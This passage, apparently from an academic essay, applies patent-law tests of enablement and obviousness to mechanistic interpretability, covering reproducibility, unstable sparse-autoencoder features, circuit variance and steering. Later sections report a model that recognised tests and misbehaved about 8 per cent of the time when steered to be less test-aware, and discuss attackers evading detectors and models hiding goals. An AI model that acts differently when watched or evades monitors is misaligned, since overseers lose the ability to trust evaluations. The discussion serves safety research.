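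If ablating a circuit cuts the model's accuracy from 90 to 18 per cent, the circuit's necessity is 0.8. A reader who gets 0.75 has probably reproduced the effect, but one who gets 0.3 has not. The account should state the acceptable difference in advance, or its authors could call almost any result close enough. A reader might also get 0.8 from a circuit that shares hardly any edges with the original. That would reproduce the effect but cast doubt on the explanation of where it comes from.

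People use "reproduce" for several activities that test different things. Re-running the original code tests whether it produces the published numbers. Repeating the analysis with new code, written from the paper's description, tests whether that description is complete. Extending the result to new inputs or models tests how widely it holds. Enablement would require independent repetition. It would also require extension, but only to the inputs and models that the interpretability claim covers, so an explanation of one model's behaviour would not have to work on any other model.

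NeurIPS, a large AI conference, requires authors to provide "some reasonable avenue for reproducibility", such as detailed instructions or access to a model, but does not require them to release their code. These rules are in its checklist, which appears in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025).

Re-running code can miss errors that independent repetition would catch. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) checked 30 pieces of interpretability research, 20 produced by AI agents and 10 by people. One agent's report gave its circuit a correlation score of 0.66. A checker who followed the method described in the report got 0.72, because the original code had used only the first 20 examples, which the report didn't mention. Anyone who only re-ran that code would have got 0.66 again and missed the discrepancy.

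More than 90 per cent of the projects had at least one reproducibility failure, but this figure probably makes the research look worse than it was. A project counted as having a failure if it failed any item on a checklist, including one about needlessly repeated code, and it passed an item only if the automated checker passed it in all three runs. Some failures were serious, however. One human-written project on removing knowledge from language models reported tests of its method's resistance to attack but did not include the code for them.

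### The Wands factors as questions about a paper

The eight *Wands* factors for judging undue experimentation translate fairly directly.

| Factor | Question about an interpretability paper |
|---|---|
| Breadth of the patent claims | Which prompts, behaviours and models does the interpretability claim cover? |
| Nature of the invention | Does the paper describe a feature, a circuit or a general algorithm? |
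| State of the prior art | Which methods and earlier results can the reader look up? |
| Level of ordinary skill | What can the reader do without help, such as training a sparse autoencoder? |
| Predictability of the field | Can the reader foresee what will happen if the prompts, settings or random seed change? |
| Direction from the inventor | Does the paper give its prompts, settings and intervention strengths, and explain how the authors chose them? |
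| Working examples | On how many prompts did the authors intervene, and how did they select them? |
| Quantity of experimentation | How much time, computing power and failure should the reader expect? |

There is some evidence on the last question. The human experts who checked projects for Bai and colleagues took 2.2 hours on average, and often more than 3.35 hours for human-written projects, even though they had the original code. Starting without it would take much longer. *CircuitKIT* (2026), which presents a software toolkit for finding and testing circuits, describes practitioners who have to write their own code to connect several codebases. They also need carefully matched pairs of prompts, which are so hard to make that circuit research has largely been confined to a few standard tasks.

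Under patent law, long hours of routine work do not make experimentation undue, so a paper should not fail merely because repeating it takes a month. Guessing which of several hundred combinations of settings the paper used is different, because a single sentence in the paper could have made the guessing unnecessary.

Patent law judges a specification as of its filing date, but an auditor has less reason to judge an explanation as of its publication date. If a new toolkit makes an old explanation easy to reproduce, she can use the explanation now, so it makes sense to judge it as of the day of the audit.

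### An effect shown on 26 prompts

Amgen described 26 antibodies but claimed the whole class. An interpretability paper can have a similar gap between what it describes and what it claims, as an example with invented numbers shows.

Suppose a developer finds a set of "known answer" features in its model. The developer states in a paper that strengthening these features makes the model answer any question it would otherwise decline because it does not recognise the subject. The developer tested this on 26 prompts, and it worked on all of them.

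If the 26 prompts were a random sample of such questions, this would be good evidence. An intervention that worked on 89 per cent of questions would have about a 5 per cent chance of succeeding 26 times in a row (0.89²⁶ ≈ 0.05), so the true rate would probably be higher. But researchers tend to publish the prompts on which their analysis succeeded. Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried with Claude 3.5 Haiku. At that rate, 26 successes could come from about 100 attempts.

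An outside tester therefore draws 200 new questions at random, 50 on each of four kinds of subject. Skilled readers strengthen the published features by the published amounts.

| Subject of the question | Intervention works |
|---|---|
| Athletes | 45 of 50 |
| Scientists | 40 of 50 |
| Medicines | 22 of 50 |
| Towns | 17 of 50 |
| All | 124 of 200 |

The overall rate is 62 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 55 to 68. The developer's statement about "any question" is false, and readers could not tell from the 26 examples where it would fail.

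The developer might reply that readers should look for other features whenever the published ones don't work, but successes found this way would not support the published explanation. Suppose readers do this for the 76 failures and find features that work in 60 cases, after testing an average of 40 candidates each time. The success rate rises to 184 of 200, or 92 per cent, but the readers have done most of the discovering themselves, as scientists would have had to do with Amgen's "roadmap". The 60 other sets of features are also evidence that the published set does not control the behaviour in general, whereas a scientist who screens antibodies and finds a new one has at least found another member of the claimed class. Trying five intervention strengths listed in the paper would have been reasonable experimentation, because the reader would still be testing the published explanation.

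The developer could instead limit its statement to questions about people, for which the intervention worked 85 times out of 100. The confidence interval is about 77 to 91 per cent, which would support "usually" but not "always". The narrower statement may well be true, but the original test was not designed to check it. The developer would have chosen this limit after seeing the results, so it should test the new statement on a new sample. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) argues that researchers should fix numerical pass marks before the analysis, so that nobody can quietly replace a failed interpretability claim with a weaker one.

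### Existence and generality

Alternatively, the developer can claim only that there is a set of features that makes the model answer on these 26 prompts. The 76 failures don't affect this claim.

Lindsey and colleagues present their case studies as "existence proofs" that certain mechanisms operate in certain contexts. For example, they found that Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes plans a rhyme before it writes the line. In one poem, features for "rabbit" were active at the end of the previous line, and suppressing them changed how the new line ended. They found such features in about half of the poems they examined. This is good evidence that the model can plan, but it does not show how often, because their tool may have missed the features in the other poems.

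*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses refusals to illustrate which claims different kinds of evidence support. If certain activations predict refusals, researchers can say that information about refusal is present at that point in the model. If changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, they can say that intervening there affects refusals under the tested conditions. They can't yet call it *the* refusal mechanism, or expect it to work against new jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards. Calling it "the" mechanism implies that no other mechanism does the same job, which an experiment on one mechanism can't show.

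An existence claim needs fairly little disclosure. The account should identify the exact model, prompt, features and intervention strength, and report what happened. One successful repetition on one prompt is enough to confirm the claim. Similarly, the earlier publication in *Agilent* had to enable only one version of the invention.

A general interpretability claim needs all this, plus a definition of the class of prompts that is precise enough for somebody else to draw a random sample from it. The account should explain how the authors chose their examples, give the success rate on a sample they did not choose, and list the known failures. Ideally, it would also identify a property that all the cases share and that explains why the mechanism should work on them, as the Supreme Court wanted for Amgen's antibodies. Held-out prompts are particularly useful, and *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*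 (2026) uses them to test whether a circuit gives the same answers as the whole model.

Circuit tracing usually produces diagrams of how a model handles a particular input. A 2025 post by Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations describes these diagrams as "execution traces", not general algorithms. A diagram can show how a model computes 57 + 39, but it does not directly show how the model adds any two numbers. Researchers have to compare many diagrams to work that out.

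### Features that differ between training runs

Even an existence claim is hard to check if readers can't find the features it mentions. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two sparse autoencoders, each with about 32,000 features, on the same part of a small language model, Pythia 160M. The autoencoders learned from the same text in the same order and differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights.

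An algorithm then paired every feature in one autoencoder with a feature in the other so that the pairs were as similar as possible overall. A sparse autoencoder has one set of weights for detecting each feature and another for rebuilding the model's activations from it. Paulo and Belrose counted a feature as shared if it was paired with the same feature under both sets of weights, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. Only 42 per cent of the features met this standard. The figure was 30 per cent for autoencoders with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, a larger model.

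Many of the unshared features were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted well when it would be active, but the other autoencoder had no similar feature. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine autoencoders, about 35 per cent of the features in a typical one still appeared in none of the others.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) reports a more encouraging result from 96 autoencoders trained on GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75 per cent of the other runs. Most features reappeared almost every time, but a smaller group almost never did. Size may explain part of the difference from Paulo and Belrose's result. These autoencoders had only about 16,000 features each, and Paulo and Belrose had found that smaller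 autoencoders agree more.

Removing the stable features damaged the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features tended to respond to superficial patterns such as punctuation and fragments of words. Individually, they rarely reappeared across runs, but together they covered much the same region of the model's activations every time. Different runs seem to divide this region into features in different ways.

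A skilled reader who trains a new autoencoder can't use the label "feature 12,314" to find the same feature in it. If the authors publish their autoencoder, anyone can find the exact feature and repeat the intervention, but this doesn't show that an independent analysis would find the same feature. Barez and colleagues recommend reporting how stable features are across seeds, which would be useful for each feature that an explanation relies on. If a feature appears in only one run out of ten, the authors can still say that a certain direction in the activations affects the model's answers, but they have much less reason to call it the model's concept of something.

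The results may not apply to every tool. Lindsey and colleagues used a different one, with a far larger dictionary of features. If separately trained versions of that tool also share fewer features as their dictionaries grow, another team that trained its own version might find a noticeably different set.

### Circuits that depend on the analyst

A circuit is an estimate based on a sample of prompts, much as a poll is an estimate based on a sample of voters. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much the estimate varies. They made 100 versions of a dataset by drawing prompts from it at random, with repeats allowed, and used each version to search for a circuit. Across three models and three simple language tasks, the average Jaccard index between two circuits was 0.56. Rewording the prompts changed the circuits less, with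 an average index of 0.80.

Changing the method could have a much larger effect. For one Llama model, some combinations of settings produced circuits whose overlap with the most typical circuit was below 0.1. Some of these circuits had fewer than ten edges, so a few borderline edges could change the overlap substantially. The index also gives trivial and essential edges equal weight. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard tentatively suggest that researchers call a circuit stable only if its average index is above 0.8 over at least 100 resampled datasets.

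Better methods can remove some of this variation. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) describes a search method that finds more consistent circuits when the data changes, with about the same faithfulness as an established method. It also reports that different sentence templates for the same task activate different circuits. A dataset that mixes templates may therefore produce a blend of several circuits. Specifying the template makes an explanation easier to reproduce but narrows its scope.

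Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, studied what this variation would mean for a regulator. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document the systems' general logic, and a company might use a circuit as evidence. Mahale used a small version of GPT-2 and a standard task in which the model identifies who received something in a sentence. He combined published choices of search method, ablation, scoring and other settings into 15,840 different analyses, each of which a competent analyst could defend. Of these, 7,561 produced a usable circuit. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement of the circuit's size and which layers of the model were mainly responsible.

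Two analyses chosen at random led to different statements 73 per cent of the time. The most common statement, reached by 41 per cent of the analyses, attributed the behaviour to a widely distributed circuit in the early layers. The second most common, reached by 28 per cent, attributed it to a sparse circuit in the late layers. Mahale proposed that a statement is fit to file only if a large majority of defensible analyses agree on it, and his most lenient threshold was 80 per cent.

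The 73 per cent figure probably overstates how often two experts would disagree. The study covers one old model and one task, and gives every combination of settings equal weight, although experts would probably favour some of them. More than half of the analyses produced no usable circuit, and about half of the usable circuits came from one scoring method. Some of the disagreement was only about circuit size. But when Mahale removed size from the statements and compared only circuits of equal size, the statements still differed about the layers 27 per cent of the time. That would be a serious problem for a regulator who wanted to know where in a model a behaviour arises.

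This makes interpretability an unpredictable field in the *Wands* sense, closer to biology than to mechanical engineering, so authors should disclose more. Publishing the settings lets a reader repeat one analysis, but she also needs to know whether other reasonable settings would have produced contradictory results. Authors should report the range of results, or at least identify which choices change the conclusion.

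### Replications and stricter standards

Some replications of circuit tracing have succeeded, mostly on small models whose weights anyone can download. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced the release of software for applying the company's method to such models, and other groups wrote their own versions. According to the joint post by Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, these efforts reproduced many of the original findings, although some parts of the diagrams remained uninterpretable or missing.

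For example, researchers gave Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, the sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. As in Claude, features for Texas became active first, then features for saying "Austin", alongside a shortcut that led directly from Dallas to Austin. This extends the finding to a model of a different size from a different developer. It does not independently reproduce the analysis of Claude 3.5 Haiku, which outsiders cannot repeat without that model's weights.

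The interpretability company Goodfire used circuit tracing, a newer method, to repeat a 2023 study of how GPT-2 continues the sentence "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a number greater than 11. Goodfire found that the model used several rough rules. One feature, active only when the starting year ended in a number close to 11, promoted larger numbers. Another promoted even numbers after odd ones, which seems useless for this task. Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* concludes that the method finds real structure, but that newer tools may represent a mechanism differently from older ones. The behaviour was easy to reproduce, but the description of how it arose changed somewhat with the tool.

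Several papers call for stricter standards. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, propose an online platform where researchers could publish replications, negative results and criticisms at any time, and turn good practices into guidelines. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) says authors should state what must be true for their evidence to support a causal conclusion. *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (2026) offers a checklist that includes whether a paper's claims are falsifiable, meaning that some possible result would show them to be wrong.

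*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) comes closest to the standard proposed here. It says that a falsifiable interpretability claim needs a stable causal unit, predictable effects when researchers intervene, and clear criteria for success or failure, and that many current interpretations lack them. Enablement would also specify a reader and limit the work that reader must do. Without these requirements, a developer could publish a falsifiable explanation that only its own staff could test in practice.

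### Different explanations that both reproduce

Even if an explanation meets every part of this standard and skilled readers reproduce it whenever they try, a different explanation of the same behaviour might do equally well.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, found an extreme case of this in a very small network. They trained it to compute "exclusive or", which gives 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network can do this in several ways, with different intermediate steps. It could check that at least one input is 1 and then rule out the case where both are. Or it could check separately for "the first without the second" and "the second without the first", and accept either.

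The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, small enough for the researchers to test every possible circuit. They found 85 that reproduced the network's answers perfectly. On average, each circuit had about 536 consistent interpretations of its neurons as logical steps, making more than 45,000 explanations in total. The researchers also started with two candidate algorithms and looked for places where the network might implement them. Both algorithms matched perfectly, in 159 ways altogether. There were multiple matches even though the tests included interventions inside the network.

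This problem, called non-identifiability, would remain even with unlimited data, because several answers pass the same tests. The instability of circuits, by contrast, may shrink if researchers use more data or better methods.

It is unclear how serious the problem is in large language models. Networks trained on several logical tasks at once had fewer valid explanations, perhaps because they had less spare capacity, and language models learn a vast number of tasks. But the number of explanations grew quickly with network size. A larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. The totals also count the same algorithm in a different group of neurons as a separate, incompatible explanation. An engineer who wants to edit those neurons would care which group runs the algorithm, but many other readers would not.

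Williams and colleagues respond that a model need not have a single correct explanation. This accounts for explanations that differ in their level of detail, but not for two that contradict each other at the same level, for example about which intermediate steps the small network takes.

Language models may present a similar conflict. According to the joint post, one group of researchers found evidence that models represent numbers as points on a helix and add them using trigonometry. Circuit tracing instead finds features that resemble entries in a lookup table, each covering certain combinations of numbers. Each result might be reproducible with its own method. The post suggests that the tools used in circuit tracing can "shatter" geometric structures, because they are trained to preserve information but not its shape. If so, ten more replications with the same tool would produce the same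 lookup table mostly because of how the tool works, and one replication with a different method would be better evidence about the model.

The objection that reproduction does not establish truth is therefore correct, but reproduction is still useful because researchers can compare two explanations only if they know how to get each result reliably. They can then look for an experiment where the explanations predict different results. For instance, if the helix account is right, moving a number's representation a fixed distance along the helix should change the total by a fixed amount, whatever the other number is. If the model uses a lookup table instead, there is no reason to expect such a regular pattern.

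Sometimes no feasible experiment can distinguish between the candidate explanations. In that case, Joshi and colleagues would have researchers identify all the explanations that fit the evidence and assert only what they have in common. That may be enough for someone who only wants to predict the model's answers. But suppose an auditor needs to know whether a bank's model infers an applicant's ethnicity in reaching its decision. If only some of the explanations include that step, what they have in common would not answer the auditor's question.

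## Working instructions without an account of why they work

When several explanations of a model's behaviour fit the evidence, engineers may be able to control that behaviour without choosing between them. Similarly, US patent law requires inventors to tell a person skilled in the field how to make and use an invention, but doesn't require them to know how or why it works.

### Patents on inventions that nobody can explain

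An inventor can hold a valid patent without knowing why the invention works. *Patenting the Unexplained* (Seymore, 2019) traces this rule to the nineteenth century. In the *Driven-Well Cases* (1887), which concerned a way of reaching water by driving a tube into the ground, the Supreme Court accepted that the inventor might not have known the scientific principle involved, but held that this did not invalidate the patent. A patent appeals court repeated the rule in *In re Libby* (1958), on the condition that the inventor disclose enough for others to practise the invention. The Federal Circuit called the rule "axiomatic" in *Fromson v. Advance Offset Plate* (1983).

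The rule holds even when nobody can explain the feature that makes an invention valuable. In 1911 the Supreme Court considered a patent on a rubber carriage tyre that sold well because it resisted tilting. A rival argued that the patent was invalid because the inventor had not explained this resistance. The Court replied that an inventor may be "baldly empirical, seeing nothing beyond his experiments and result".

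*In re Cortright* (1999) concerned Bag Balm, an ointment made for cows' irritated udders. An inventor found that it could treat baldness in people, but the patent office rejected the application, partly because it offered no proof of how the ointment worked. The Federal Circuit held that the office was wrong to require that proof. The resulting patent gives instructions on how much ointment to rub in and when to expect hair, but only a speculative account of the cause.

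In Seymore's main hypothetical example, a researcher discovers that penicillin cures stomach ulcers. She can describe the right dose and report that she has treated patients successfully, but she does not know why the treatment works and cannot name any bacterium that penicillin might be killing. Her specification would still be good enough for a patent on the treatment. The example resembles real events. Doctors first reported treating ulcers successfully with penicillin in 1951, when most scientists believed that the stomach was too acidic for bacteria. Scientists did not agree that the bacterium *Helicobacter pylori* causes ulcers until 1994.

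Patent law tests what a reader can do with a specification. The specification passes if a doctor can cure ulcers by following it, and the doctor does not have to explain why the cure works. An interpretability standard that copied this test would define whose abilities count, but it would not directly measure whether that person understood the model.

### Seymore's proposal to reward explanations

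Seymore thinks the public gets too little from such patents. Other researchers have to find the mechanism themselves, and the delay can be harmful. Bayer patented aspirin in 1900, but nobody worked out how it relieved pain until 1971. That discovery led to much new research, including work on using aspirin to prevent heart disease and strokes.

Some inventions, such as the paper clip, need no explanation because anyone who sees one can work out how it works, with help from a physics textbook if necessary. Seymore calls these inventions "transparent" and calls others "opaque", such as the baldness treatment, because nobody can discover their mechanism by looking at the product.

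For opaque inventions in particular, Seymore proposes a second, optional level of disclosure called "mechanistic enablement". Inventors could still get a patent by explaining how to make and use the invention. Those who also explained how and why it works would find it easier to get broader patent claims. In the ulcer example, the researcher applies for three patent claims of increasing breadth:

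| Drugs covered by the patent claim | Instructions only | Instructions and mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Penicillin | Enabled | Enabled |
| All penams, the subclass that shares penicillin's two-ring core | Not enabled | Probably enabled |
| All beta-lactam antibiotics, a class of thousands of compounds | Not enabled | Perhaps enabled in part |

With only the instructions, a chemist has no good reason to expect that other penams will cure ulcers, because the researcher tested only one drug. Suppose the researcher then finds that *H. pylori* is involved and that penicillin stops the bacterium from building its cell wall. The chemist can now expect related drugs to work too if they attack the bacterium in the same way.

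The mechanism helps because it lets the skilled person predict untested cases, but other information could do the same. For example, the shared sequence that would have helped Amgen could support a broad patent claim even if nobody knew why it mattered. Seymore's reward is therefore for successful prediction, with or without a mechanism.

Seymore would also protect researchers from infringement suits when they make or use a patented invention to discover its mechanism, as long as they intend to publish what they find. The Federal Circuit has exempted almost no such experiments. Under the proposal, inventors could still sue if they had already disclosed the mechanism, but not otherwise.

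The best defence of the present rule is that it gets useful inventions to the public early. US law generally gives the patent to the first inventor to apply, so inventors have a strong reason to hurry. If they had to explain the mechanism first, some would apply years later, others would keep the invention secret, and some could never apply. Doctors first used the painkiller paracetamol in 1894, and scientists still had not agreed on how it works when Seymore wrote.

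This is a good argument against making explanations compulsory, and Seymore accepts it. It is weaker against an optional scheme, although inventors who wanted broader patent claims would still have some reason to delay. They might also avoid investigating a drug's mechanism in case they found the drug was unsafe. Patent examiners, who have between 8 and 25 hours for each application, would have more to check.

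### Mechanisms that turn out to be wrong

A wrong explanation does little harm if the instructions work and nobody relies on the explanation for anything else. It does more harm when it determines how much a patent covers. An inventor in 1951 might have believed, like most scientists, that excess acid caused ulcers, and written that penicillin worked by reducing acid. The treatment would still have cured patients, but the explanation would have appeared to support a patent claim covering other acid-reducing drugs, and it would have given readers no reason to try other antibiotics.

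Seymore would deal with honest mistakes through the existing procedure for correcting patents. If an inventor fabricated a mechanism to get broader claims, the patent would be unenforceable. Seymore also expects examiners to know enough about their fields to spot implausible mechanisms. This seems a poor safeguard, because experts once dismissed the correct explanation of ulcers as "whimsical". A better one would be to test a prediction that goes beyond the original instructions, such as that a chemically different drug that kills the same bacterium will also cure ulcers.

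Interpretability researchers have also had to revise proposed mechanisms, even for small networks that they reverse-engineered carefully. Barez and colleagues describe studies of networks trained on group operations, such as combining two ways of reordering a list into one. In 2023, Chughtai and colleagues proposed an explanation of the algorithm the networks had learned. A second team argued in 2024 that this explanation was incomplete and proposed another. In 2025, a third team showed that both were incomplete and presented a broader account that included them.

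Such mistakes are usually more serious in interpretability than in patents, because a wrong explanation of a model may leave the reader with nothing useful unless it came with a working method for controlling or monitoring it.

### Whether control amounts to understanding

Suppose engineers can reliably reproduce a behaviour and turn it on or off. Some philosophers define understanding as an ability, and whether these engineers already understand the behaviour by that definition depends on which ability it requires.

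The philosopher Henk de Regt argues that scientists understand a phenomenon when they can explain it with a theory that is intelligible to them. The explanation must also fit the observations and be consistent. One sign that a theory is intelligible is that scientists can recognise its characteristic consequences without exact calculation (de Jong and De Haro, 2025, *Technological Understanding*). For example, someone who understands that a gas consists of moving particles can see that heating it in a sealed container will raise the pressure. Whether a theory is intelligible depends partly on the skills and background knowledge of the scientists using it, so this account also makes understanding relative to a community of readers.

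De Jong and De Haro extend the idea to technology. On their account, people understand a technology if they can recognise how to use it to achieve a practical aim. This is closer to patent law's "make and use", but it still requires people to anticipate what the technology will do in different circumstances.

People can have this ability without being able to put it into words. *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2020) points out that people learn how a system works by adjusting a lever or an input and watching what happens. It treats the ability to bring a system into new desired states as a sign of understanding. It matters that the states are new, because someone can reach a familiar state by repeating the same steps.

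A hard case is a reader who follows instructions perfectly but cannot say what would happen if a condition changed. Suppose a doctor uses the penicillin patent and cures every patient whose ulcer comes from *H. pylori*. The next patient's ulcer comes from taking ibuprofen, and tests find no bacteria in her stomach. The doctor doesn't know whether penicillin will help her. Anyone who knew that penicillin cures ulcers by killing bacteria could say that it probably won't.

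The doctor has the ability the patent required, but on de Regt's account he does not understand the cure. *A theory of understanding for artificial intelligence* (2024) describes a similar case in which Bob has an excellent driving record, but only when he follows the prompts of a safety system. He does not understand safe driving as an unaided driver does, though he might have a form of understanding that depends on the system. We could likewise say that the doctor understands the treatment with the help of the patent, but the patent cannot help him with the new patient because it does not mention her condition.

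One objection is that a single question is an unfair test, since experts also get questions wrong. The doctor might also have failed because he didn't know a relevant fact, such as that ibuprofen can cause ulcers. A fair test would ask about several different changes and supply the necessary facts, as the colleague did by reporting that there were no bacteria.

Another objection is that the patent could include an instruction about ibuprofen. The doctor would then answer correctly, but he would be no better prepared for the next unexpected patient. The test should therefore use questions that the document does not answer directly. If the doctor kept getting such questions right across a wide range of conditions, it would be hard to deny that he understood the treatment, even if he couldn't explain it.

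Someone can therefore control a thing under familiar conditions without understanding it, but control that extends to unfamiliar conditions is good evidence of understanding. This evidence is not conclusive, because a general rule of thumb might work for the wrong reason. Someone can also understand a thing without being able to control it. A pharmacologist may know exactly how penicillin kills bacteria but be unable to manufacture any.

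Enablement comes closest to testing understanding when a patent claim is broad, because the skilled person then has to make versions that the specification does not describe, and knowing why the described ones work may help. If the claim is narrow, following the instructions may be enough. Similarly, readers may learn nothing about the model by re-running an interpretability paper's code.

Not knowing why instructions work has practical consequences, even if they have always worked. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) argues that people who control something without understanding it cannot contest or correct it. If penicillin stopped working, for instance, a doctor who did not know why it works would not know whether to suspect a bad batch, a resistant strain of bacteria or the wrong diagnosis.

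### Pragmatic and ambitious interpretability

Interpretability researchers disagree about how fully they need to understand a model. Those who pursue pragmatic interpretability judge methods by whether they succeed at useful tasks, while those who pursue ambitious interpretability try to give a full account of how the model works.

Steering is a common pragmatic method. As Barez and colleagues describe it, researchers write pairs of texts that differ in one respect, such as whether the speaker gives in to pressure. They run both texts through the model, record its activations at a chosen layer, and average the differences:

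*v* = (1/*k*) Σ (*h*⁺ − *h*⁻)

Here *k* is the number of pairs, and *h*⁺ and *h*⁻ are the activations for the two texts in a pair. As the model writes, the researchers add *αv* to its activations *h* at that layer, where *α* sets the strength and direction of the change. They can do this without knowing how the model produces the behaviour or why adding *v* changes it.

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* takes its main example from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests, apparently because it had become better at recognising when it was being tested. When researchers used steering to make it less aware of being tested, it misbehaved in about 8 per cent of cases. They did this with a very incomplete understanding of what was happening inside the model. Their best steering vector came from a single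 pair of prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better despite years of research on them.

The best argument for the pragmatic approach is that useful tasks stop researchers from fooling themselves. Google DeepMind's team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, and measured progress by how accurately and sparsely they reconstructed a model's activations. The scores improved, but the team couldn't tell what an improvement meant for understanding the model. It learned more by trying to use the autoencoders. The researchers had expected detectors built from their features to cope better with unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) presents the team's decision to put work that researchers can test on today's models ahead of complete understanding.

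The Google DeepMind team also doubts that complete reverse-engineering is feasible soon. When researchers ablate one part of a model, other parts can compensate, so the results may not show what the ablated part normally does. The team recommends starting with simple methods and developing more complex ones only when those fail. The survey by Barez and colleagues gives this some support, reporting that carefully worded prompts often control models better than methods that alter their activations.

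A strong argument for the ambitious approach is that people who know why a method works are more likely to know when it will stop working. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a personal essay by a member of OpenAI's interpretability team, compares unexplained methods to fixing software by changing settings until the problem goes away. The fix may last, but the person who made it can't tell what would break it. Knowing what would break a method is particularly important for future models, which may differ greatly from those researchers can test today. Understanding the mechanism could also help distinguish a model that behaves well because it has good aims from one that only pretends to have them.

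Barez and colleagues report that steering vectors often work less well on tasks that differ from the examples used to create them. A vector that reduces toxic language on a standard test might fail on new slang or in another language, and the model would keep producing text with no sign that the steering had stopped working.

However, that doesn't show that a full explanation is achievable. One commenter on the essay argued that AI systems contain too much detail for any person to understand completely. Even a reliable answer about one part would require ruling out hidden structure elsewhere that might change the answer. The essay concedes that full understanding may be impossible, and that every existing technique scores zero on the strictest tests. Progress on simpler circuits is encouraging, but most of it comes from small models.

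The two approaches overlap because a metric can test understanding, although *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a post by yogesh on a personal blog, tells researchers to "either commit to understanding the machine or commit to moving the metric". In one experiment that Google DeepMind cites, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal, and other teams tried to discover it. Another possible task is to predict which small change to a prompt will stop a model from deceiving its user. On the ability account, researchers who can do this in unfamiliar cases understand something about the model, whichever approach they prefer.

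Williams and colleagues argue that mechanistic explanations in science generally are valuable partly because they reveal how to change or control a phenomenon. An ambitious explanation should therefore eventually help with practical tasks, and if it never does, there is reason to doubt how much researchers have understood. The main disagreement is over whether research without an immediate use will prove useful soon enough, and whether useful but partial knowledge will apply to future models.

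### When an unexplained method is enough

Whether someone needs to know why a method works depends on how they will use it and what other checks they have. The judgements below are the author's own.

An unexplained steering method is good enough for finding problems that people can then confirm. In the Sonnet 4.5 tests, auditors could read what the model did and decide whether it was harmful. But steering may damage a model in ways that cause bad behaviour, and Google DeepMind calls ruling out such side effects a core difficulty. The 8 per cent figure is therefore better evidence that the original tests were unreliable than of how often the unsteered model would misbehave. Finding no misbehaviour under steering would not have shown that the model was safe, because the steering might not have worked.

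A developer could also reasonably use unexplained steering to make a chatbot flatter its users less, as long as the developer kept measuring the effect and could easily turn the steering off, because mistakes would usually be minor and fairly easy to notice. For a chatbot giving medical advice, the developer would need much stronger evidence that steering worked for all the relevant kinds of patient and question, and other safeguards in case it failed.

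A developer can use a detector without knowing how it works to choose which conversations a person should review, provided the developer regularly tests it on recent examples. Suppose the detector catches 95 per cent of dangerous requests in English but only 40 per cent in another language. If 2 per cent of dangerous requests are in that language, the detector catches about 94 per cent overall. If that share rises to 30 per cent, the overall rate falls to 78.5 per cent. The developer can find this weakness without understanding the detector, but has to think of testing each language separately. A developer who knew that the detector relied on particular English words would have had reason to run that test before the failures occurred.

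A detector's past success is much less reassuring when someone is trying to defeat it. An attacker can look for requests that the detector misses, and training a model to satisfy the detector may make the behaviour harder to detect without stopping it. An explanation of why the detector works may help defenders predict which changes would get past it, but doesn't guarantee protection, since attackers can use the explanation too.

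An unexplained method is not enough to establish that a model has no hidden goals. A detector that finds none may have missed them, and testers cannot try every situation in which they might affect the model's behaviour. Barez and colleagues regard ambitious interpretability as the most appropriate approach for guaranteeing the absence of harmful behaviour in the long term. Present methods are far from providing such a guarantee, so a developer should report what it tested and found without claiming that the model has no hidden goals.

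Sometimes the auditor's question is about the mechanism itself, such as whether the bank's model uses applicants' ethnicity to reject them. Even a detector that perfectly predicted ethnicity from the model's activations couldn't show that it does. The auditor would have to intervene on the model and check that the intervention had not changed anything else relevant to the loan.

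## Obviousness and what an explanation adds to existing knowledge

An auditor who intervenes on a bank's model might learn only what she already expected, such as that the model relies on applicants' incomes. Even if the finding is true and easy to follow, she might wonder whether it was worth the effort. Patent law tests whether an invention adds enough to what people in the field already had. An invention that is new, useful and fully described still can't be patented if a person skilled in the field would have found it obvious.

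### The Graham inquiries

*Graham v. John Deere Co. of Kansas City* (2020), from the United Nations trade body UNCTAD, summarizes the 1966 case that gave US courts their framework for obviousness. Courts must first establish the scope and content of the prior art, the differences between it and the patent claim, and the level of ordinary skill in the field. They then decide whether a person with that skill would have found the differences obvious.

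Courts may also consider evidence from outside the technical documents, such as the invention's commercial success, a long-felt but unmet need, and others' failure to find a solution. If the solution had been obvious, somebody would probably have used it sooner. Experts' scepticism also suggests that an invention was not obvious, as in *Environmental Designs*, where two chemists had doubted that the general approach would work. Commercial success is weaker evidence, because a product may sell well thanks to advertising or a low price.

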